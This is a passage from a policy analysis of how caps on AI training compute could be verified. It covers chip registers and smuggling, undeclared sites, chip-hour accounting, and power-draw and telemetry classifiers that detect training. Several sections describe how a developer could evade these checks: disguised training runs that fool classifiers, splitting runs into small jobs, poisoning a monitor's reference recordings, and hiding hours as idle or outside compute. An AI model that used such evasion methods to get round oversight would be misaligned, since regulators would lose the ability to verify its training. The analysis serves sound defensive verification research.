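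All of these tests also need the chip to be switched on and connected. They can't reach a chip stored in a warehouse, or one in a secret data centre that its operator has cut off from the internet. If the chip is on the register, the verifier can see that it failed to respond and treat that as a warning. If it was never registered, the verifier won't know that a response is missing.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

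The Chip Security Act would make some of this compulsory for American chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Act was still not law in early December, but that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

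The proposed Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which would accept periodic on-site audits in place of timed signals and give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" needn't mean random, so a company could prepare for each audit. The objection is sound, but a bigger gap for a compute cap is that the bill covers only exports, so it wouldn't apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia.

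Industry statements conflict on whether tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not put this in writing.

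Nvidia now publicly offers Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers to report on the health and inventory of their chips. Nvidia designed the software's location feature to use communication delays with its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. But Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*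 (2026) points out.

Converge Digest reports that the software runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200), but that signed proof of a chip's identity works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia also runs the servers that locate the chips it sells, which would be a problem for a treaty. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as back doors, and it seems unlikely to accept Nvidia's readings as neutral evidence.

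### Smuggled chips and chips sold before any register

A register started tomorrow would already be missing some chips. Most public figures on smuggling are in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites the nonprofit C4ADS, which identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says Nvidia has counted every one of its chips there. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* mentions an American criminal case involving $160 million of chips and a Financial Times report that $1 billion of chips entered China in three months of 2025. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a US senator's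 office, which refers to at least eight networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

The table converts these figures at $35,000 per chip, an assumed price that includes a share of the server.

| Figure | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS: chips on regional trade routes, 2022–2025 | $13.4 million | 400 |
| American criminal case | $160 million | 4,600 |
| Eight networks, at the minimum | $800 million | 23,000 |
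| Financial Times: three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 29,000 |
| C4ADS: purchases linked to Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | 130,000 |

These figures can't be added together because they may count some of the same chips, and the last row counts purchases, not proven smuggling. The first row includes only what one investigation could document. The Super Micro case is probably larger than most of these, since prosecutors allege it involved billions of dollars of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Tens of thousands of smuggled chips seems like a cautious estimate, and more than 100,000 is quite possible. Either amount would matter a great deal under a 10²⁵ cap. Even if investigators recovered 90% of the 29,000 chips in the Financial Times' figure, the remaining 2,900 would be enough for a secret run.

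Governments could set a deadline for companies to declare chips they bought legally before the register existed, then compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Some chips would remain unaccounted for because they were smuggled, lost, badly documented or deliberately hidden. A cautious verifier would count all of them as working hardware. If 20,000 H100s were unaccounted for, they could deliver about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be very hard to verify whatever happened inside declared facilities.

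Waiting for old chips to wear out won't close the gap quickly. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 98% of the chips would still work after five years. The rate probably rises with age, and newer chips will make old ones uneconomic for honest users, but any training done on old chips still counts toward a FLOP cap, even if it is unprofitable.

### Looking for undeclared sites

If the register has a gap, the verifier has to look for places where the missing chips could be running. Larger sites are easier to find because they use more power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its server, network equipment and cooling. The table shows what a secret site would need to reach each cap in 100 days.

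| Cap (FLOP) | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 410 MW |

A 410 MW site is very hard to hide from satellites because it needs large buildings, its own substation, heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, and takes months to build. A 41 MW site would still be visible, but an analyst would have to tell it apart from an ordinary data centre or a factory. For comparison, the landlord that ended Megaspeed's contract in Malaysia had 68.4 MW to reassign, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be enough for about 49,000 H100s. A 4 MW site uses about as much electricity as a large hospital and could fit inside an existing industrial building. Satellite images alone would probably show nothing unusual at that size, and they are close to useless for finding a 0.4 MW site.

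Electricity records can reveal smaller undeclared sites. A utility would notice a new customer drawing 4 MW around the clock, but not if the chips were inside a smelter that used far more, or if the site generated its own power. Chips also turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the site has to release, but a factory releases heat too.

These judgements are based on physical size. There appears to be no published test of how often satellites or power records would reveal a hidden AI site of a given size. Even for known sites, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of methods only as low, medium or high. A cheat could also divide 2,900 chips among ten sites of 0.4 MW each, though the links between them would be slower.

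Purchase records can help find chips in a building of any size. At the price assumed above, 2,900 H100s cost about $100 million, and they need some 360 servers, plus network switches, cables and cooling. Each order leaves records with a supplier, a bank or a customs office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing customers' stated uses for chips with their actual business, and searching corporate filings for hidden owners. Both checks work better on new purchases than on chips that have changed hands several times.

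Informants matter most for small sites, because a site's exposure to them depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of reporting the site in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If ten know, it is 18%. A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would try to make people more likely to report chip smuggling by paying them between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean. Such a reward would reach a company's contractors and resellers more easily than the staff of a rival state's secret programme. To find that kind of programme, the verifier would have to depend on its own intelligence services.

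According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began judging each state on everything it knew about that state's capabilities. The same approach would suit the search for hidden chips, since most single clues have innocent explanations. A warehouse that draws 4 MW might be a cold store, but if its tenant has also bought enough network switches for 360 servers and claims to sell furniture, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

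## Accounting for every chip-hour in a declared facility

Once inspectors know how many chips a facility has, they can work out the most computing it could have done. Over 90 days, the 50,000-chip facility has 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours. In compute accounting, inspectors subtract from this total the chip-hours used by declared and checked workloads and those in which the operator can prove that chips were idle. They assume that the operator used all the remaining chip-hours for one forbidden training run. The facility passes if even that run would have stayed under the cap.

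The accounts for one quarter might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 108 | 100% |
| Customer service, declared and checked | 54 | 50% |
| Permitted training and experiments, declared and checked | 43.2 | 40% |
| Idle, with proof | 5.4 | 5% |
| Remainder | 5.4 | 5% |

### How large the remainder can be

An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and a run of 10²⁴ takes about 700,000. The 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours could have produced 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under a cap of 10²⁵ but almost eight times a cap of 10²⁴.

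To get the limit for any facility, divide the cap by everything the facility could deliver in the period:

tolerable remainder = cap ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time).

The example facility could deliver about 1.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The tolerable remainder is therefore about 6.5% of capacity under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.65% under a cap of 10²⁴. Under a cap of 10²⁶ it is 65%, so inspectors could fail to account for half the facility's chip-hours and still know that no run there had exceeded the cap that quarter.

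These figures depend on how efficient a secret run would be. A developer who reached 60% utilisation would need 4.3% of capacity to break the 10²⁵ cap. Training in 8-bit at 40% utilisation would take about 3.3% of capacity, if the cap counts 8-bit operations in full. Inspectors should assume the most efficient run they think possible, because underestimating its efficiency would make the test too easy to pass.

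An operator can also hide chip-hours by overstating how many its declared work took. Suppose customer service needs 45% of the facility and the operator reports 50%. Every customer request in the records may be genuine, yet 5.4 million chip-hours are free for something else and never appear in the remainder. Inspectors therefore need to estimate how many hours each workload should have taken. To do this, they need to calculate the best utilisation the cluster could achieve on that workload, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. The calculation is especially hard for customer service, where chips spend part of their time waiting for the next request.

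### Larger facilities, longer periods and several sites

A fixed cap becomes a smaller share of capacity as a facility grows or the period gets longer. The figures in the table are for H100s at an assumed 40% utilisation.

| Chips | Period | Tolerable remainder, 10²⁴ cap | Tolerable remainder, 10²⁵ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90 days | 6.5% | 65% |
| 50,000 | 14 days | 4.2% | 42% |
| 50,000 | 90 days | 0.65% | 6.5% |
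| 50,000 | 1 year | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 200,000 | 90 days | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 555,000 | 90 days | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The last two rows match a real expansion by Elon Musk's company xAI, which was growing from more than 200,000 chips to 555,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* says total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the example facility grew that fast, its 6.5% tolerance would fall to 2% after one year and 0.6% after two. Accounts that are accurate enough now would soon not be, unless their accuracy improved just as quickly or the cap went up.

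The 42% tolerance for a fortnight is misleading because a developer can save a model's weights, stop, and resume in the next reporting period. The tolerance should instead be based on the longest time a secret run might last. If the example facility leaves 5% of its chip-hours unexplained every quarter, each quarter's remainder is under the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a year's total is 3.1 × 10²⁵, about three times the cap. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours, and it is hard to say when they could safely drop old hours from it.

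Remainders at different sites add up in the same way. Ten facilities like the example, each with 5% unexplained, would pass a 10²⁵ FLOP test individually, but together they could deliver 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter. They would pass as a group only if their average remainder stayed under 0.65%. Treating them as a single cluster is cautious, because training one model across ten sites is harder than training it in one building.

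Combining the totals from ten sites helps with honest measurement errors. If each site's total is off by about 1% and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined total is off by only about 0.3%. The errors don't cancel if every site uses the same faulty software, or if one company underreports at all ten.

Chips missing from the register count against the same allowance. If inspectors think a company could be hiding 1,500 H100s, those chips could deliver 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That leaves 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for unexplained hours at the example facility, and cuts the share of its chip-hours that can go unexplained from 6.5% to 3.5%.

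### A procedure for keeping the accounts

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a detailed four-step procedure for producing accounts like these. They call the result a verified compute allocation disclosure. They aim to limit the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable, which they call capabilities work, but an inspector could use much of the same data to check a per-model cap.

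1. **Log every workload.** The company keeps a database of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, plus links to any jobs or AI agents they started. Inference entries give the model, the number of tokens and whether the outputs feed into training. One sample entry is a research job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, with the names of its training script and dataset.
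2. **Convert, classify and estimate idle time.** The company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and people then separate capabilities work from everything else, which is often a difficult judgement. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because of spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that nobody had started using.
3. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company discloses the share of compute in each category, its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to enter the sample.
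4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion step matters less under a per-model cap than under a cap on shares. With a per-model cap, if inspectors subtract H100 hours from H100 hours and GB200 hours from GB200 hours, they only need to convert the remainder, and a 10% mistake in the ratio changes the remainder by at most 10%. With a cap on shares, the ratio affects the whole calculation. Suppose half a company's chips are a newer type, 2.5 times as fast as the others, and it does all its research on them. Research then takes 71% of its compute. If the company rates the new chips at only 2.0, the reported share falls to 67%.

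This accounting works only if the log records the chip type, and ordinary logs sometimes don't. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* reports on a cluster that has supplied about 810,000 chip-hours so far this year. It explains that the cluster's accounting software records that a job used a chip but not which model, so those hours can't be converted exactly into compute.

The first column below is Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure. Their blog version, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

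| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with outputs that feed training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column is close to what one real company reports. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These are estimates of spending, not chip-hours, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among these uses. But they come from a stock market filing, where false statements carry legal risk. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to go through a similar channel, starting with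 the safety framework that California's act requires and later moving to financial reports or a regulation with real penalties.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies strong reasons to exploit the procedure's weak points. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The figure is their own estimate for a proposed system, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

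If the error is 6% of all compute, it amounts to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the example facility over 90 days. That is just within the tolerance for a 10²⁵ cap, but about nine times too large for a 10²⁴ cap. Over a year the error grows to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds both caps. These figures assume that a secret run would reach only 40% utilisation, so a slightly more efficient run could exceed the 10²⁵ cap even within 90 days. A 10²⁶ cap would be much easier to verify, because 6% of this facility's compute would take more than two and a half years to reach it.

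An error of that size matters less when the cap limits a share of compute. Larsen and Dean discuss limiting capabilities work to 15% of a company's compute. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than its allowance. The overrun would be serious, but the auditor could still distinguish this company from one that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work. Such accounts are therefore better at showing that a company has greatly changed how it uses its chips than at ruling out that it trained one forbidden model.

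### Why other slowdown rules need accounts too

Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development, other than switching the chips off, depends on accounts like these. A company could use chips that the regulator can't see to carry out a large training run without the required approval, or to run its models without the required monitoring. To enforce either rule, someone has to verify that the visible chips did what the company claims and that the company used no others. Lifland rates his confidence in his arguments as "medium", and he and Larsen publish on the same blog, so their agreement isn't independent support.

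Lifland's argument applies to a rule Anthropic adopted in November. After training a new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as safety research. A log of every workload would let an auditor look for forbidden uses of the new model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. With a 6% error, 3,000 of the example facility's 50,000 chips could run the new model for the full 14 days without appearing in the accounts. Lifland seems right that a waiting period can't be verified without accounts, but the accounts may have to be much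 more accurate than those for a training cap.

Several other proposals would need them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard limit on the total compute that companies use for research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that if automated AI research becomes too risky, governments should give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example to inference and new applications. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that verifiers can check today or in the near future. That is plausible for the amount in known facilities, but whether verifiers can check the allocation depends heavily on how small an error the rule can tolerate.

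According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed a measure of progress that isn't based on compute. It would use the perplexity of companies' base models, meaning how badly the models predict text, to help pace development. A regulator could test perplexity directly on any model it has, but it would still need some way to know that the company had no better model elsewhere, which is the problem Lifland describes.

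Few published objections address compute accounts specifically, since the proposals are only weeks old. One, on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that agencies have only the powers Congress gave them, and no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. Passing a new one might take longer than the proposals' schedule allows. This is a good reason not to expect an agency to impose the accounts quickly, but a binding training cap would need a new law anyway, and that law could require the accounts.

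Other objections concern audits of AI companies in general. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that these audits will lack enforcement power, and says that companies give the outside evaluators they already host less access than they promised. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, and that OpenAI usually removes confidential information from them. When OpenAI edited one outside report, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said their main conclusions survived. An auditor of compute accounts has to be free to publish the size of the remainder even when the company dislikes the number, which reveals very little about how the company builds its models.

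### How false accounts show

A company that trains a forbidden model on declared chips has to record those chip-hours as other work or leave them unexplained. A false entry tends to conflict with another record, often one that another party holds.

**Mislabelled jobs.** If a company records training as serving customers, it reports more chip-hours for serving than its customers' requests could have used. Suppose the example facility reports 20% of its quarter, or 21.6 million chip-hours, as serving a model with 200 billion parameters. Each token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the chips achieve 10% utilisation on this work (an invented figure), they should have processed about 19 trillion tokens. If customers' bills cover only two-thirds of that, 7.2 million chip-hours are unexplained, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Bills are good evidence because customers have copies, but the test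 also depends on the assumed utilisation. If honest operators might achieve anything between 6% and 10%, an honest operator could show the same gap.

Research categories are smaller, so a forbidden run would take up a larger share of one. In the allocation after the shift, 11% of compute goes to other research, and a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 6% of that category at the example facility. A random sample of 30 projects would have an 84% chance of including part of the run, and six fortnightly samples would almost certainly include part of it. The auditor would still have to recognise the run, and the company's description may not be enough. Looking at the code and rerunning part of the job would be a better test.

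AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. A cheat could respond by splitting the run into small jobs, which is called compute structuring. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would need about 7,000 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each. An inspector who checks only the longest entries would miss them, but each job has to continue from weights saved by an earlier one, so records of what each job read and wrote should link them. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to detect such splitting, using realistic assumptions about what providers can see.

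*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that accounting standards be hard to game and also avoid discouraging responsible risk management. These aims conflict when a company does safety research. If safety tests count toward its compute cap, the company has a reason to run fewer of them, but if they are exempt, it has a reason to label other work as safety testing. Inspectors can reduce the conflict by exempting safety tests from the cap while still checking them like any other work.

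A company could hide training by overstating its idle time. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle. The same share at the example facility would be 7.6 million chip-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the entire tolerable remainder under a 10²⁵ cap. The company's own estimate is therefore not enough, and idle hours without proof have to stay in the remainder.

Some kinds of idle time are easy to prove. An inspector can see that nobody has connected a new rack, and a power meter can show that a server is off. It is harder to prove that hot spares are idle, because operators keep them switched on, ready to replace chips that fail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current a chip draws can confirm that it was idle. A simpler rule would be to credit each facility with a small fixed number of hot spares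 and require it to switch off the rest.

Rental prices also make claims of large amounts of idle time suspicious. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 7.6 million idle hours would cost the company about $23 million in three months. Demand is also high. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60% in the past year, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A company that claims 20% of its chips were idle should therefore have to explain why it didn't rent them out. A claim of 7% would be unremarkable, even though 7% is enough to hide a violation.

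Even a perfect account of one facility doesn't cover the computing a company does in facilities owned by others. Anthropic, for example, gets compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to UA.News' *Anthropic потратит до $567 млрд на вычислительные мощности*. Inspectors therefore need accounts for each company as well as for each facility. Every hour that a cloud provider sells to a developer should appear as a sale in the provider's records and a purchase in the developer's, so a developer who hides the purchase needs the provider to hide the sale too.

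Matching fails when the provider isn't part of the system. The Hindustan Times describes a broker who searches the world for spare capacity and found AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. A site like that is too small for a large run, but a developer could rent many of them, and payments would then be the best evidence. Dean and Larsen count outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because a company can move work outside without telling an explicit lie. They would require the company to state in each disclosure that it does no work on outside compute.

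If the example facility rents 30% of its chips to other companies and nobody checks what those tenants do, the whole 30% belongs in the remainder, and the facility fails a 10²⁵ test even if its owner is honest. The owner would have to require tenants to log their work as a condition of renting.

Some chip-hours belong in two categories, because a company may answer a customer's question and later train on the answer or a paraphrase of it. Dean and Larsen put such traffic at 2% of compute in their first example and count it as capabilities work. At the example facility, 2% is 2.2 million chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP at 10% utilisation. If the cap counts generating training data, that would use most of a 10²⁴ FLOP allowance before training began.

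The inference log has a field for outputs that feed into training, but the company may not have decided which outputs to keep when the request is made. Inspectors would do better to check the training datasets. If they find text there that matches stored customer conversations, they can trace it to the log entries for those conversations and correct them.

### Customers whose data nobody may keep

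Some customers pay for a promise that the company won't store what they type or what the model answers. TrustAtlas' *Zero data retention* describes this as a term in a contract, not a technical guarantee. The service discards the content after returning the response, though security logs may keep limited details about the request. Hospitals are typical customers for this, and enforcing a compute cap is not a good reason to break the promise.

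Dean and Larsen's log leaves out the transcripts for these customers. The auditor can still see the account key, model, token count and chip-hours, and can compare the hours with the bill, but can't establish what the work was for. If 40% of the customer traffic in the second allocation came under such contracts (an invented share), about 20% of all compute would have no readable content, three times the tolerable remainder under a 10²⁵ cap. A company could label its own research traffic as a private customer's, and a company that wanted to use another developer's model for research could ask for the same contract.

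The auditor can gather evidence of what a private account is used for without reading its requests. One check is whether the account belongs to a real organisation that pays the normal price and plausibly needs that many tokens for its business. Software could also classify each request during processing and keep only a label such as "medical" or "AI research". It would make mistakes, and customers would have to agree to it, but the log would then contain some evidence of purpose without any of the text.

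Auditors also need to check the promise itself. The security researcher HD Moore planted trackable secrets, such as unique web addresses, in nearly two million requests to AI services. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, about two-thirds of the requests to one Chinese laboratory's models that asked for no data collection or retention led the laboratory's systems to contact the planted addresses. This suggests that an auditor shouldn't treat a no-retention label as proof that the content went nowhere else, though it doesn't prove that the laboratory trained on the requests.

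Even without transcripts, the logs contain much that companies want to protect, including dataset names, experiment sizes and each customer's usage. A domestic auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals. A rival state's inspectors shouldn't see them at all, so treaty designs automate the reading. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes processing the records in an isolated environment that releases only a disclosure in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a small, tamper-proof processor to each AI chip. These processors would combine their readings into a signed statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues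 are confident that some version would work, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

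## Telling training from permitted work by power draw and chip readings

Compute accounts start from labels the operator supplies. If the example facility labels 54 million chip-hours as customer service, an inspector would like to test that label without reading customers' requests or the company's code. Chips use power and memory in different patterns during training and inference, so physical measurements can provide some of the evidence.

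### Why training leaves a trace

To train a model, a chip repeatedly runs a forward pass, runs a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations, and updates the weights. Inference uses only forward passes, so training on a given text takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that it also takes about three times as much energy. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period, but can't avoid it without skipping the weight update.

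This argument is of limited use because an inspector who sees high power use doesn't know how much text the chips processed. The weight update is easier to recognise. It moves a lot of data in and out of memory but involves little arithmetic, so the chip spends most of that time waiting and its power draw briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update distinguished training more than any other feature did.

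Inference has two phases. The model first reads the user's prompt, processing many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much longer waiting for memory. Prompt-reading is therefore easy to mistake for training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training, so an inspector has to look at how the readings change over time.

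### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips already report basic data about their own operation, called telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory the job occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None of these readings reveals a model's weights or training data. They tested nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in 1,404 runs totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

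They used these runs to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It used 30 seconds of readings at a time to determine whether the chip was training a model. Across the whole collection, it was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate).

A cheat would probably use a disguise that the classifier had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them, and ended up with 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they then trained it on all the families but one and tested it on the one they had left out. Mean accuracy was 95.2% on disguises designed without looking inside the classifier, and 92.2% when they included those designed by looking inside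 it. (Gargiulo and Kulp misquote this second figure as 98.2%.) The hardest family mixed small updates to part of a model into a lot of inference, and the classifier caught only 42.6% of it.

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The 42.6% therefore applies to a developer who has a new disguise and knows how the classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to stealing the classifier from the regulator and call it a disaster scenario. For a treaty, this seems like a normal assumption, since a rival state has intelligence services. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier, so anyone can practise against it, and a regulator would need to keep its own version secret.

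Another result suggests that inspectors should combine the chip's readings with measurements of the whole computer's power. Rahman and Tajdari also measured the latter for 49 workloads, using an ordinary smart plug. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, so the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the AI chip reported. The gap was only 68 to 80 watts for honest AI and scientific work, a difference that the chip's own readings didn't show.

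### A probe on the power cable

Software under the operator's control reports the telemetry, so the method also needs protection against forged readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. The inspector owns the probe, and the operator can change what it measures only by changing what the chip does.

They tested one H200, measuring its current about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 ordinary recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 conditions without AI, including an idle chip, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. With only about 38,000 measurements a second, its accuracy was still 94.6%, so a much cheaper device might be enough.

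Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on four disguises, each time training it without the disguise being tested. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which resembled the disguise that had defeated Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, between 48% and 88% of the time. They then added a rule for detecting the brief dip in current during a weight update, which raised detection to at least 98%.

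That improvement deserves some caution. They wrote the rule for a disguise they already knew, so the improvement doesn't show how well the probe would catch a new disguise designed to hide the dip. They also set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, there were false alarms. All their inference recordings were of models processing prompts, so they never tested the classifier on a model generating answers, which is a large part of serving customers.

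The disguises cut the rate of training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that normally takes 7 million chip-hours would take between 10 and 23 million, which is 9% to 21% of everything the example facility can supply in a quarter. A developer that disguises a run from the probe therefore has more chip-hours to hide in its accounts. The developer may lose less in a shared facility, because some disguises fill the time between training steps with inference, and the company still gets paid for that inference if it is real work for customers.

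### Checking for the declared work instead

A classifier of this kind needs examples of training, preferably including every way of disguising it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson instead records what the permitted work looks like on the chip and flags anything that differs, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how the operator might cheat.

Kimpson used the same kind of probe on one H200, with a small model of 168 million parameters. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and idling. On the test day he hid 188 scoreable training episodes among the declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

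No disguise in the tests did well against this method, but the tests were narrow. A company that serves many models under changing load would have to let the verifier record every kind of work, and nobody has measured how that burden grows. In one check, the monitor used a reference recorded over a few minutes of a single run and flagged 29% of the same work on other days. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did harmless, undeclared non-AI work.

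The verifier also has to control how the reference is recorded. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitor may treat training as normal from then on. In one of Kimpson's tests, including training in about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one disguised run completely. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work, just as a working monitor would. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and later run known training on the chips to check whether the monitor detects it. This training has to closely resemble disguised runs, because the compromised monitor still detected ordinary training.

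He also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers. One, trained on disguised examples, caught all three disguised runs he gave it but also flagged 100% of his ordinary prompt-reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading but completely missed one of the disguised runs. Both studies used the same chip model, but their recording methods and workloads differed, apparently enough to make the published error rates a poor guide.

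### Timed tasks on chips nobody trusts

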